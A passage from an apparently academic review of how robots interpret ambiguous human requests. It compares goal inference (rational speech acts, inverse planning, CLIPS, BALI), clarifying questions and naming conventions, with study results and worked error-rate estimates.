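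Each check also takes some of the requester's time, which is why Christiano objected to machines that always ask. A robot could interrupt only before actions that are hard to undo. It might light up a key for two seconds and then fetch it unless someone objects, but wait for a definite yes before reaching past the glass. The robot doesn't need a model of the requester to know that glass breaks and that a key can go back on its hook, but it might need one to know how much this requester would mind losing the glass.

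## Inferring the requester's intent

When a robot displays its reading of a request or asks about it, the requester settles what they meant. In the alternative, intent inference, the machine works this out. It treats the request, and whatever the requester does around it, as evidence about a goal, and then helps with the goals it calculates are likely. The calculation with the three red keys and the coat was a small example, using invented probabilities for how people talk and move. Researchers have two standard ways to calculate such probabilities, one for words and one for movements.

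### Words chosen to be understood

The rational speech act model turns Grice's account of conversation into arithmetic. As Tan and colleagues summarise it, speakers choose words with the listener in mind, and listeners interpret the words in light of that choice. Reasoning of this kind could go round for ever, so the model starts from an imaginary listener who takes words literally:

1. The literal listener, L₀, spreads belief evenly over everything the words fit.
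2. The speaker, S₁, wants a particular key and prefers words that would lead L₀ to it.
3. The pragmatic listener, L₁, hears the words and works out which key would have led S₁ to choose them.

In symbols, with k for a key and w for the words,

S₁(w | k) ∝ L₀(k | w)^α

L₁(k | w) ∝ S₁(w | k) × P(k).

The sign ∝ means that the results still need scaling so that they add up to one, and α sets how strongly the speaker prefers clear words. Suppose that the requester can say only "the red key" or "the tagged key". All three keys are red, and only the desk key has a tag. With α at 1, the model gives these figures:

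| Key | L₀ after "the red key" | L₀ after "the tagged key" | Chance that S₁ says "the red key" | L₁ after "the red key" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desk (tagged) | 1/3 | 1 | 1/4 | 1/9 |
| Cupboard | 1/3 | 0 | 1 | 4/9 |
| Shed | 1/3 | 0 | 1 | 4/9 |

A speaker who wants the desk key would do better to mention the tag, so they say "the red key" with a probability of only (1/3) ÷ (1/3 + 1) = 1/4. A speaker who wants one of the other keys can only say "the red key". The pragmatic listener therefore assigns a probability of 1/9 to the desk key and 4/9 to each of the others, which happen to match the results from the invented chances. This time the robot only had to assume that people try to be understood, without a figure for how often they mention tags. If α is 2, the desk key's probability falls to 1/21.

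The pragmatic listener models a speaker who models a listener, so it is at level 4. It also has to know which words the speaker was choosing between, which depends on what the speaker thinks the robot can see. No phrase in this game distinguishes the cupboard key from the shed key, so the robot has to use information other than the words.

### Movements towards a goal

Inverse planning uses what the person does. For each goal the person might have, the robot works out how someone with that goal would probably act, and then compares these predictions with what it sees. People don't always take the best route, so the usual assumption is the Boltzmann formula:

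P(step | goal) ∝ exp(β × V(place the step leads to)).

V is the value of being in that place for someone with that goal, and it rises as they get closer to the goal. β measures how reliably people choose good steps. When β is 0, they move at random, and when it is very high, they almost always take the best step.

Suppose the requester stands in a hall between the shed and the cupboard, and can only take one-metre steps towards one or the other. Let V be minus the distance to the destination in metres. A step towards the shed brings it a metre closer and puts the cupboard a metre further away. With β at 1, someone bound for the shed takes that step 88% of the time, and someone bound for the cupboard takes it 12% of the time. If the robot starts with even odds, one step towards the shed raises the shed's probability to 88%, and a second raises it to 98%. With β at 0.5, the robot needs two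 steps to reach 88%.

This robot attributes a goal but no beliefs to the person, so it is at level 2. Its reasoning is much like inferring a reward function from a demonstration, but it has to infer the goal while the person is still walking.

The robot also has to decide what to do while it is unsure of the goal. An assistance game treats this problem as a two-player game with a shared payoff, in which only the person knows the goal. The robot benefits from learning the goal as well as from helping, and the person benefits from acting in ways the robot can interpret. Solving the game would give each of them a best strategy, but Tan and colleagues point out that this is generally too hard to compute and that the solutions may require more strategic skill than people have. They therefore fix a simple model of the person and look for the robot's best response to it, so the robot's performance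 is limited by the model's accuracy.

### Guessing the goal and being told it

Early evidence that inference helps came from *Goal Inference Improves Objective and Perceived Performance in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Liu, Hamrick and colleagues, 2016). In the study, 196 people worked online with simulated robots to finish five or six on-screen tasks as quickly as possible. Either partner could do some of the tasks alone, while others needed both at once. The participant clicked on a task to send a cartoon figure to it, and the robot headed for a task of its own.

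Each participant met three robots. The fixed robot kept to its first plan unless the plan became unworkable. The waiting robot replanned each time the participant's figure reached a destination. The third robot replanned while the figure was still moving. For half of the participants, it used the Boltzmann formula to infer the destination from the figure's movement, and for the other half, it got the destination from the participant's click.

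If the figure had travelled in a straight line, the inferring robot would nearly always have been right at once. Liu and colleagues therefore made it set off to one side and curve back. As a result, the robot was wrong about the destination in about 27% of time steps, ranging from 15% to 41% depending on the layout. It was still worth having:

| Comparison | Average time saved per round |
|---|---|
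| Waiting robot over fixed robot | 0.52 seconds |
| Inferring robot over waiting robot | 0.47 seconds |
| Robot with the click over waiting robot | 0.69 seconds |
| Robot with the click over inferring robot | 0.34 seconds |

The last row compares two different groups of people, so it doesn't equal the difference between the two rows above it.

Wrong guesses did little harm because they were easy to reverse. The robot reassessed its guess at every step, so an error only moved it a short way in the wrong direction. But a robot that reached past the glass on a wrong guess might not be able to undo the mistake.

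The fastest robot got the person's goal from a click on a task instead of inferring it. By a fixed convention, a click meant that task, regardless of who clicked or why. The robot still assumed that the person would do the remaining tasks in the best order, as the other robots did. The experiment is good evidence that a robot should identify the person's goal early, but inference was the second-best way to do so. People also rated the robot with the click slightly higher, by 0.36 points on a seven-point scale. The person and the robot went for the same task 1.5% of the time with that robot, 8.6% with the inferring robot and 14.6% with the waiting one.

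The comparison understates the effort of signaling with a click, because participants had to click anyway to move their figure and the timer stopped while they chose. Someone carrying a tray would have to put it down to press a button. Liu and colleagues proposed inference for such cases, where people can't or won't keep announcing what they are about to do. But many jobs already produce a signal of this kind, such as a scanned label or a ticked item on a list, and a robot that ignores it and instead infers intent from how people walk makes its task harder.

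### Combining words with movements

Tan and colleagues' program, CLIPS (cooperative language-guided inverse plan search), infers a person's goal from both their movements and their words. For every goal the person might have, it plans what the person and the robot would do together. It picks a few important upcoming actions from that plan, such as handing over a key, and uses a language model to estimate how likely the person would be to ask for those actions in the words they used. It then multiplies this probability by the probability of the person's movements given that goal to get the goal's weight.

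The program leaves the robot's own movements out of the evidence. If it counted them, goals that need no help would best explain why a robot had stood still so far, so the robot would keep standing still.

Finally, the robot takes the action with the lowest expected cost across all the goals, weighted by their probabilities. It can therefore help without being sure which goal the person has. In one puzzle, the person asks the robot to unlock a red door, but there are two red doors. CLIPS chooses the one that leads to two of the gems the person may want, because the other doesn't lead to both.

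Tan and colleagues tested the program on 30 puzzles with keys, doors and gems, and on 25 problems in a simulated household. The table gives precision, roughly the share of the robot's help that was right, and recall, the share of the right help that the robot gave. For the puzzles, the table shows the better of the two literal interpreters they tried.

| Method | Puzzles: precision | Puzzles: recall | Household: precision | Household: recall |
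|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPS | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| CLIPS without the movements | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.59 | 0.96 |
| CLIPS without the words | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.61 | 0.84 |
| Literal interpreter | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| 100 people | 0.83 | 0.85 | not tested | not tested |

In the puzzles, most of the advantage came from asking what plan would lead someone to give the instruction, and the version that ignored the person's movements still reached a precision of 0.90. In the household tasks, that version was slightly less precise than the literal interpreter. The words alone were not enough there because many instructions left out a number, as in the request for "the forks and knives".

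The literal interpreter's recall is low partly because, in some puzzles, a person asks for one red key but needs two to reach the gem, and the literal interpreter brings only one. CLIPS brings both, which helps if it has the right goal. If it has the wrong goal, the robot does something nobody asked for. That matters little when the robot is fetching keys, but it matters more when an AI system is sending a resignation email.

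These gaps don't indicate how much an ordinary household would gain. Tan and colleagues included ambiguous and incomplete instructions in the problems to test how well a robot copes with them. They also allowed only one instruction in each puzzle, since more would have made the goal trivial to infer, though ten of the household problems had more than one. This is a sensible way to test inference, but a second sentence from the person, such as "the one nearest the yellow door", might have supplied much of what the program had to infer, and a literal interpreter could have used it too.

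When Tan and colleagues measured how efficient the help was, their simulated person also followed the kind of joint plan that CLIPS assumes people follow. Real people may not behave as assumed, as Milli and Dragan found with people who were supposed to be teaching. The tests also involved only four possible gems or six to twelve household tasks. CLIPS checks every possibility, a method that Tan and colleagues say breaks down when there are too many.

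CLIPS represents what the person wants and plans to do. It has no variable for what the person believes, and it assumes they see the board as it is. If someone had moved a key while the person's back was turned, CLIPS would misinterpret them. The gains over literal interpretation therefore come almost entirely from modeling goals. A ban on mind models that started at level 3 might leave most of the program intact, although not the language model that scores the words.

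### Language models as guessers

Tan and colleagues tested GPT-4V, a general-purpose language model, on the same puzzles without a hand-built planner. It did badly, with a precision of 0.39. Saad, Murukannaiah and Singh got better results with later models in *Theory of Mind in Action* (2025), using 20 problems adapted from the same puzzles. Eight had clear instructions, six had incomplete ones and six had ambiguous ones. The table shows how often each model identified the gem the person wanted.

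| Who interpreted the instruction | With two worked problems | With seven worked examples |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50% | 85% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 60% | 80% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 5% | 30% |
| 52 people | 80% | not tested |

All three models are old, and newer ones would probably do better. With 20 problems, the difference between 80% and 85% is a single problem. The models also needed seven examples of correct reasoning to match people who had seen two, so part of their gain may have come from familiarity with this sort of puzzle.

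The figure for people is the more lasting result. The participants were students with a technical background who spent ten to fifteen minutes on each problem, yet they misjudged the goal about one time in five. On the hardest problem they were right 56% of the time. Some of these errors may come from the puzzles, which required participants to reason about walls and detours as well as instructions. But a robot that inferred people's goals as well as other people do would still bring the wrong thing fairly often when a request was unclear.

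### A teammate that people found more understanding

Inferring intent can also fail to help when the partner is a real person. In *Mutual Theory of Mind in Human-AI Collaboration*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) had 68 people make burgers with an AI teammate in a simulated kitchen. The aisles were narrow, orders expired, and beef left too long in the pan caught fire. The teammate ran on GPT-4o mini, a small model of the time, and a set of ready-made cooking rules.

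Each participant played three games with each of two versions of the teammate. In the theory-of-mind version, the language model regularly wrote a short note on the person's habits and intentions and on how the teammate should adapt. In one note, it wrote that the person seemed to start with the most urgent orders and to prepare the bread first. The other version wrote no notes. Participants knew only that there were two teammates of different colours.

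Zhang and colleagues also varied who could send messages, and tested each arrangement with a separate group of 16 to 18 people. The table shows average team scores, counting each person's best game with each version.

| Who could send messages | Without notes | With notes |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 177.2 | 180.8 |
| Only the person | 175.6 | 168.5 |
| Only the teammate | 168.5 | 169.7 |
| Both | 163.8 | 165.0 |

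The notes had no significant effect on the score, but participants agreed more strongly with the statement "I feel the agent understands me" after playing with the version that wrote notes. The difference was about a third of a standard deviation, which is small but unlikely to be due to chance.

In an earlier trial with a rule-following program in the person's place, the notes seemed to help. Scores averaged 136 over ten games with the notes and 115.5 over ten games without them. People may have made the notes less necessary. Many said they watched the teammate, worked out its intentions and adjusted, which would leave the teammate less to gain by adapting to them.

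The experiment is limited evidence against mind models. The version without notes still ran on a language model that received the history of the game, so it was hardly at level 0. Zhang and colleagues tested the value of adding a step of explicit reasoning about the person, in one design. The groups were also so small that the experiment could have missed a modest benefit.

People's ratings of a robot don't always reflect its performance. They did in Liu's experiment, where people preferred the robots that made the team faster. But in the kitchen study, people felt better understood by a teammate that brought no measurable improvement. People may therefore check a robot less than they should if it seems to understand them.

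Messages did not help either. Groups that could not send them scored highest, and groups in which both sides could send them scored lowest. Most people who could send messages averaged less than one per game, and participants said that messages added to their workload. This favours robots that watch, at least in fast work, because clarifying questions would have taken up the same attention.

### Goals that nobody listed

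The robots in Liu's and Tan's experiments chose from a short list of goals, but a person in a kitchen might be making almost anything. *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2025) describes BALI, a system meant to work without such a list. The person states a loose preference, such as "I want something sweet and healthy", and starts cooking, taking turns with the robot. A language model suggests dishes that would fit and revises its suggestions after each action. The robot plans a few moves ahead and favours actions that suit the preference and as many of the likely dishes as possible.

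Ghose and colleagues tested the system on 967 simulated meals that averaged about 23 steps. They measured how often the robot's best guess was right over the course of a meal, how often the right dish was among its top three guesses, and how many extra steps the meal took.

| System | Best guess right | Right dish in top three | Extra steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small language model alone | 56.4% | 87.3% | 13.1 |
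| BALI, no questions | 57.5% | 98.1% | 4.9 |
| BALI with a small model and questions | 75.2% | 98.8% | 4.1 |
| BALI with a larger model and questions | 78.9% | 98.9% | 3.1 |

Without asking questions, BALI guessed the dish hardly more accurately than the language model alone, but it wasted far fewer steps. This seems to be mostly because it did not commit to a single guess. If the dish is probably oatmeal or a parfait, for example, fetching the oats is useful either way. Asking questions was the best way for the robot to identify the dish, and about two questions per meal raised the accuracy of its best guess by nearly 18 percentage points.

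Even then, the best guess was wrong more than a fifth of the time. A list still helps a great deal. When the robot had all 30 recipes in advance, with many recorded ways of making each, it asked an average of 1.2 questions, after which it was right 95% of the time and wasted no steps.

The simulated cooks made no mistakes and never changed their minds. Ghose and colleagues also ran three trials with a real robot and members of their research group who had not worked on the project. The robot needed 12 to 14 seconds to decide on each step. After one person asked for "something quick" and began a smoothie, the robot started blending when it should have kept fetching ingredients.

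### Goals that change midway

A robot that is nearly certain of a person's goal is slow to notice when the person drops it. *Hierarchical Intention Tracking with Switching Trees for Real-Time Adaptation* (Huang, Mun and colleagues, 2025) deals with this by allowing for a change of goal at every update. The robot assumes that the person keeps the same goal with probability κ and otherwise switches to one of the others, each equally likely.

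The requester in the hall shows the effect. Suppose that the robot is 99.9% sure they are going to the shed, and they turn round and walk towards the cupboard. With β at 1 as before, the probability of the shed changes like this:

| Robot | At first | After one step back | After two | After four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assumes the goal is fixed | 99.9% | 99.3% | 94.8% | 25% |
| Allows a 10% chance of a change at each step | 99.9% | 55% | 14% | 2% |

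The second robot favours the cupboard two steps sooner. It is also less stable, because a single step back to let someone pass cuts its confidence to just over half. Someone has to choose κ, and the right value depends on how often the people in that house change their minds.

Huang and colleagues add a check for whether the robot has misread the person's intent. Their robot arm presses parts together while a person lines them up. If it infers that the person wants to guide it by hand, perhaps because an assembly has gone wrong, it moves towards them. It then tracks whether the person accepts or rejects that interpretation, and returns to its own work if it was mistaken.

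In a second kitchen study, *I've Changed My Mind*, Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2025) try to detect the moment a person changes plans. The robot knows 30 recipes and keeps several selections of the person's past actions. When none of the selections fits any recipe, it concludes that the person has switched. It then keeps only the actions that many recipes share and looks for a new recipe that explains them. In a trial, a researcher acting as the cook switched from a berry smoothie to a fruit parfait. The robot detected the change when the researcher put the yoghurt into the glass instead of the blender. An older method that updates its beliefs from recent actions recognised the parfait only at the last step.

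Across 870 pairs of recipes with simulated cooks, the robot identified the new goal sooner than competing methods did. But it can't detect a change until the person does something that no single recipe explains, and by then it may have fetched several things for the old recipe. A mistake can also look like a change of goal. Ghose and colleagues included simulated cooks who made a mistake in one step out of ten, and their method still outperformed the others.

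### Robots that make people show their goals

A robot can also arrange matters so that the person's next action gives the goal away. Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2026), in *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition*, call the useful moments critical decision points. These are situations in which people with different goals would do different things next. For a situation s, after a history of actions H, they add up the disagreement between every pair of goals i and j:

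M(s, H) = Σ D(πᵢ, πⱼ).

Here πᵢ gives the probability of each next action for someone with goal i, and D measures how much two of these distributions differ, for instance from 0 when they are identical to 1 when they have nothing in common. While the requester walks along a passage that leads to the desk, the cupboard and the shed, M is 0. Where the three routes split, each of the three pairs of goals adds 1, so M is 3. A robot unsure which key to bring could carry all three to that spot and see which way the requester turns.

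In the kitchen, the robot makes the person's intent easier to infer by doing the steps that many recipes share, such as fetching spoons and water. Each step is done only once, so the person soon has only the steps that distinguish one recipe from another. If the ingredients would suit either a salad or a stew, the robot finishes collecting them and leaves the person to put the kale in the bowl or the pan.

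Simulated meals took 18.7 steps on average when nobody wasted any. With this method the team took 0.7 extra steps, compared with 7.0 to 11.0 for three other methods, including an earlier version of the same idea. In two trials on a real robot, the team took one and three extra steps with this method and seven to ten with the others. These differences are large, but the conditions were favorable. The robot had the full list of 30 recipes, the simulated cooks kept to one goal, and one of the researchers was the cook in both real trials.

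For someone with their hands full, such a robot may well be more pleasant than one that asks questions, but the person gives it information without knowing it. Ghose and colleagues also used the method in a game of hide-and-seek, where a robot had to catch a hider controlled by a person. The robot steered the hider, who would have preferred to keep their strategy private, towards places where the next move would reveal it. It caught the hider sooner this way than by searching at random or closing in whenever it saw them.

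Here the robot uses the same method to help people and to work against them, the combination that worried Kumar and Garrabrant. The method requires very little understanding of people. The robot represents what people are trying to do but not what they believe, so a ban on mind models that started at level 3 would permit this method.

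## Ambiguity and error rates side by side

A program that inferred people's goals chose its help with a precision of 0.97, pilots read back 0.77% of their instructions wrongly, and people who checked formal specifications judged 45% of them correctly. These figures don't rank the methods, because each measures something different, on different kinds of request. It helps to keep three quantities apart:

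- The ambiguity rate is the share of requests, in a stated set, that leave more than one reading open, given what the machine can observe.
- The misreading rate is the share of requests on which the machine acts on a reading the requester did not intend. Dropping the right key doesn't count.
- The cost of avoiding a misreading is the time, questions or preparation that somebody spends to prevent it.

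The first two are connected. If A is the ambiguity rate, x the share of ambiguous requests that the machine misreads and y the share of clear ones, then

misreading rate = A × x + (1 − A) × y.

If the robot picks at random among three red keys, x, the error rate on ambiguous requests, is two-thirds. The error rate on requests that seem clear, y, can also be above zero, since the guest's "red key" seemed clear to the robot but meant another key. Giving objects distinct names lowers A, the share of requests with more than one reading. Inferring what the requester meant, or asking, lowers x without changing A.

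### How often instructions are ambiguous

Evidence on the ambiguity rate comes mainly from corpora, or collections of instructions that people gave to real or imaginary robots. Nishikawa and colleagues found 17% of their own instructions ambiguous, and cite a figure of 21% from *Interactively Picking Real-World Objects with Unconstrained Spoken Language Instructions* (Hatori, Kikuchi and colleagues, 2017). Hatori's team photographed about twenty household objects at a time, scattered over four boxes, and paid online workers to write instructions for moving each one. The workers had to identify the object uniquely, in the words they would use with friends. The researchers deliberately included several objects of the same kind.

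The robot's own software flagged the 21% of instructions counted as ambiguous. It scored every object from −1 to 1 for how well the object matched the instruction, and flagged the instruction if another object came within a set margin of the best score. A person might find many of the flagged instructions clear, and might question others that the software did not flag. The researchers had also removed test instructions that failed to specify their target properly, which probably lowered the figure.

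*Spatial References and Perspective in Natural Language Instructions for Collaborative Manipulation* (Li, Scalise and colleagues, 2016) used human judges and a stricter rule. Online participants saw pictures of 15 blocks in four colours and typed instructions for a partner across the table to pick one up. Four raters then decided, without making any inferences, whether each instruction could refer to more than one block. "Surrounded by three blocks" could count as ambiguous, because a block might be partly or fully surrounded. *Natural Language Instructions for Human-Robot Collaborative Manipulation* (Scalise, Li and colleagues, 2018) describes the same data and gives the example of "near you". One listener might take it to mean nearest the edge of the table, and another nearest their right hand.

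| Instructions | Who judged | Rule | Share ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300, household objects on a table (Nishikawa and colleagues) | One experienced annotator | Several objects fit, or the description is wrong | 17% |
| 898, household objects in boxes (Hatori and colleagues) | The robot's software | Another object scores nearly as well as the best | 21% |
| 1,400, coloured blocks (Li and colleagues) | Four raters | More than one block could fit, with no inferences allowed | 35% |
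| The same 1,400 | The same raters | The wording depends on a viewpoint it doesn't state | 32% |

The last two figures overlap, so they can't be added. "The block on the far right by itself" doesn't specify whose right is meant, but only one block stands alone. "The closest green block" doesn't use left or right, but it leaves open what the block should be closest to. The raters also agreed less about whether several blocks fitted (0.68) than about viewpoint (0.85), on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

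None of these studies sampled everyday requests. The writers in the first two were trying to be unambiguous, which should make the rates too low. But the researchers filled the scenes with similar objects and the writers could use only text, which should push the rates up. For *Embodied Referring Expression Comprehension in Human-Robot Interaction*, Islam, Gladstone and colleagues (2025) recorded 66 people making nearly 14,000 references to objects in front of a robot. Afterwards, 97% said they preferred to combine speech with gestures such as pointing. A robot that can interpret pointing will face fewer ambiguous requests than these corpora suggest.

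Recordings of people at work could give a better base rate. Lukin and colleagues recorded about 34 requests in each trial of up to 20 minutes, while a hidden operator sorted out miscommunications before passing instructions on. Counting how often the operator had to ask for clarification would show how many requests a human listener couldn't act on, at least in that exploration task.

### Whose left and whose right

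Li and colleagues also measured how often people misread the instructions. They showed each instruction to ten new participants, who clicked on the block they thought it meant. The participants chose correctly 80% of the time when the wording didn't depend on a viewpoint, as in "the block closest to you". When the wording depended on a viewpoint but didn't say which, they chose correctly 62% of the time and took about 18 seconds instead of 11.

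Stating whose left was meant hardly improved accuracy. Instructions that gave the partner's viewpoint, such as "the block on your left", had an accuracy of 66%, which wasn't significantly different from that of instructions with no stated viewpoint. Requesters may therefore do best to avoid "left" and "right" altogether. But people probably used these words more in difficult scenes, which would account for some of the lower accuracy.

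Across all instructions, the participants picked the wrong block about three times in ten. People did no better with written route instructions, reaching and identifying the destination in only about two-thirds of trials (MacMahon, 2007). A robot that misreads some requests may be doing as well as a human helper who has only the text.

If a requester does use left or right, the robot needs some way to choose a viewpoint. Liu, Xiao and Chen (2022), in *Perspective-Corrected Spatial Referring Expression Generation for Human–Robot Interaction*, had 130 people describe objects to a partner sitting opposite. More than half of the 933 descriptions involved no viewpoint. The researchers coded the rest by hand, and found that the choice depended heavily on the landmark:

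| Landmark | Speaker's view | Listener's view | Landmark's own view | Compass directions | Number of uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The speaker ("on my left") | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 21 |
| The listener ("on your right") | 4% | 96% | 0% | 0% | 98 |
| An object with a front, such as a toy car | 4.5% | 4.5% | 90.5% | 0.5% | 200 |
| An object without a front, such as a block | 67% | 20% | 12% | 1% | 144 |

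A robot that always assumed the speaker's view would have been right for 130 of these 463 uses, or 28%. A robot that looked up the most common view for each kind of landmark would have been right for 392, or 85%. That rule is a fixed convention that fits in a four-row table, so the robot can stay at level 0. The 85% is somewhat inflated because the rule comes from the same descriptions it is scored on. Most of the rule's errors involve objects without a front, and a robot might do better to ask about those.

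### The studies in one table

The next table gives one or two results for each method. Results in the same row can be compared fairly safely, but those in different rows cannot, because the tasks and quantities differ.

| Method | Task and sample | Quantity measured | Figure | Level of modelling | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names for objects | 51 ambiguous instructions, simulated tabletop (Nishikawa and colleagues) | Instructions completed | 31.4% without names, 62.7% with | 0 | Whoever names the objects, and everyone who has to remember the names |
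| Fixed phrases with readback | 1,169 air traffic instructions (Lennertz and colleagues) | Wrong readbacks | 0.77% | 0 for the comparison, though people know more | Pilots and controllers, in training and in every exchange |
| Translation into logic | 599 commands for a rover (Schön and colleagues) | Wrong formulas | 4.6% for the small translator | Close to 0 | Engineers, and whoever checks the formula |
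| Checking a specification | 62 people, 30 specifications each (Siu and colleagues) | Correct judgements | 45% | 0 | The requester |
| Copying demonstrations | 200 runs with two objects swapped (Zhang, Li and colleagues) | Reaches to the requested object | 21% for π0.5 | 0 for the copying itself | The people who record demonstrations |
| Asking "this one?" | 16 people, ten scenes each (Shridhar and Hsu) | Questions per scene | 1.16, against 1.91 for a simpler robot | 0 | The requester |
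| Asking for a second description | 898 written instructions (Hatori and colleagues) | Right object chosen | 88.0% without asking, 92.7% with | 0 | The requester, on 21% of instructions |
| Asking for missing details | 40 instructions per session from two simulated speakers (Bila and colleagues) | Correct structures | 89.4% for Claude Opus 4.5, with 18 questions | Unclear for a language model | The requester |
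| Inferring goals from words and movements | 30 puzzles (Tan and colleagues) | Precision of the help | 0.65 for literal reading, 0.97 for inference | 2 | Designers, who list the goals and model the person |
| Inferring goals from movements | 196 people online (Liu, Hamrick and colleagues) | Time saved per round over a robot that waits | 0.47 seconds with inference, 0.69 with a click | 2 | Designers, and the person if they have to click |
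| Inferring goals and asking | 967 simulated meals (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues) | Best guess right | 57.5% without questions, 75.2% with | 2 | Designers and the requester |

The number of questions needed to avoid one misreading gives a common scale for some of these results. Hatori's software would have asked 21 questions per 100 instructions, and the answers reduced its wrong choices from 12.0 to 7.3, which is between four and five questions for each misreading avoided. In Bila's block-building task, a flawless builder that asked about every missing detail would need three questions per mistake avoided, and one that asked only the unreliable speaker would need one and a half. Asking four or five questions is worthwhile to prevent a broken glass, but not to prevent a wrong key.

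Preparation is harder to compare, because people do it once and benefit later. In Nishikawa's experiment, names prevented about 13 failures per 100 instructions, so on average a name prevents one failure for every eight requests that use it. A mug that someone wants every day is well worth naming, but a spare key that people request at most once a year perhaps isn't.

### An illustration

Combining the base rates with the test results gives a rough illustration, not an estimate, of how often ambiguity might lead to errors. This assumes that 17 to 21 of every 100 requests are ambiguous, the machine never misreads a clear one, and it handles the ambiguous ones as well as each method did in its own test.

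| Method and test | Share right | Wrong per 100 requests if 17 are ambiguous | Wrong per 100 requests if 21 are ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literal reading, puzzles | 0.65 | 6.0 | 7.4 |
| Goal inference, puzzles | 0.97 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Goal inference, simulated household | 0.87 | 2.2 | 2.7 |
| People, puzzles | 0.83 | 2.9 | 3.6 |
| One well-chosen question, campus scenes | 0.885 | 2.0 | 2.4 |

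On the puzzle figures, literal reading goes wrong on 6 or 7 requests in 100, and inference on fewer than 1. On the household figures, inference goes wrong on 2 or 3 in 100, about as often as a literal robot that asks one good question about each ambiguous request. Asking interrupts the requester 17 to 21 times per 100 requests, and it works only if the robot notices which requests are ambiguous.

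The first four rows use precision, the share of the help that was right, and subtracting it from one doesn't give an error rate. If the requester needs two keys and the robot brings one of them, its precision is perfect, but the requester still can't open the second door. If the requester needs one key and the robot brings it along with a wrong one, its precision is a half, though the requester has what they asked for. The figure for literal reading is also imprecise, with a standard error of 0.08, and two standard errors either way would give a range of 3 to 11 wrong in 100.

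The larger limitation is that Tan and colleagues wrote their puzzles to test inference. The two studies of household objects provide a check independent of those puzzles. Without names, Nishikawa's robot failed on 69% of the ambiguous instructions and 38% of the clear ones. If ambiguity explains the whole difference, it caused about 5 failures per 100 instructions. Hatori's software chose the wrong object for 36% of the instructions it flagged and 5% of the rest, which on the same assumption gives between 6 and 7 failures per 100.

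These results are close to the illustration's figure for literal reading. The agreement is partly luck, since poor visibility as well as poor wording made the software uncertain. Still, 5 to 7 misreadings in 100 is a reasonable guess for a robot that picks objects from a crowded table, takes descriptions literally and never asks for clarification. The estimate is of little use for software agents or for side effects such as the broken vase, because these corpora contain only requests to move objects.

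### What distorts the comparison

To test how a system handles ambiguity, researchers choose or write ambiguous requests. *AmbiK Dataset of Ambiguous Tasks in Kitchen Environment* contains 500 ambiguous kitchen tasks, each paired with a clear version, so half of its tasks are ambiguous by design. Shridhar and Hsu designed some of their robot trials so that two-thirds required the robot to relate one object to another and a third required it to take a viewpoint. The gap between two systems' error rates therefore depends on which cases the researchers chose, and it will usually shrink when most requests are easy.

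Many of the partners were not real people taking part in a conversation. Tan's team scripted the movements and words in their puzzles, basing them on exchanges they had observed. Bila's speakers and Ghose's cooks were programs. Hatori's study also reached its 92.7% without dialogue. When the software flagged an instruction, the researchers gave the software another worker's description of the same object, choosing the one that shared the fewest words with the first. This assumes that a requester would answer every question with a new and mostly accurate description. By subtraction, the second description raised accuracy on the flagged instructions from 64% to about 84%.

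Failures of perception also look like misunderstandings. When seven people gave spoken instructions to Hatori's real robot arm, it chose the right object in 75.3% of 97 trials, compared with 88.0% on the photographs, even though it could ask questions. The researchers attributed the drop mainly to camera position and lighting. Colour was a particular problem, because an object that looked orange to the person could look red to the robot. Tan's program received an exact description of the board, so comparing its 0.97 with the 62.7% that Nishikawa's robot achieved with names would mostly show the effect of having to see.

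Most of the robots in these studies are old, and better cameras and newer models will reduce errors of this kind. The ambiguity rate should change more slowly, because a better view of three identical keys doesn't show which one the requester has in mind.

Finally, a literal interpreter looks worse if it has to act on every request. In Tan's experiments, neither the literal interpreter nor the program that inferred goals could ask which red key the person wanted. Tan and colleagues point out that people ask questions when they are confused, and they leave this ability to future work. The experiments therefore show that inferring is better than guessing, but they don't compare inferring with asking, and the two gave similar results in the illustration.

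### Several methods with the same people

A cleaner test would give the same people the same tasks using conventions, questions and inference in turn. Liu, Hamrick and colleagues came close with their simulated robots, but they tested inference and clicks on different people. Liu, Xiao and Chen tested several methods on the same people, but with the roles reversed. Their robot described an object on the table, and the person sitting opposite had to point to it.

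Seventy-two people each worked through four of twelve scenes. In every scene they heard five descriptions, which chose the viewpoint for words such as "left" in different ways:

1. Always the robot's view.
2. Always the person's view.
3. A view chosen at random.
4. The view that people had used most often with that kind of landmark.
5. The combination of views most likely to lead a listener to the right object, according to a model of how people interpret such descriptions.

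The fifth method was the most accurate, at almost 80%. The fourth, which is essentially the four-row convention, did significantly worse than the fifth but better than the other three. The two differ when a description contains more than one relation, as in "the triangle in front of the block on my left". The fourth method picks a view for each part separately, so it may switch halfway through. People usually keep to one view, as they did in 23 of 32 such descriptions in the earlier recordings.

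This favours modelling the listener over following a convention, and a convention based on a survey over an arbitrary one. But the model in the fifth method contains only percentages for people in general, and nothing about the goals or beliefs of the person at the table. Engineers could probably recover much of the method's advantage by adding one more convention, to keep to a single viewpoint within a sentence.

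The experiment has limits even as a test of descriptions. Each person heard five descriptions in the same scene, so earlier ones may have influenced how they interpreted later ones. Even with the best method, people pointed to the wrong object about one time in five. None of the five methods let people ask "my left or yours?", which would have taken a couple of seconds and might have worked better than all five.
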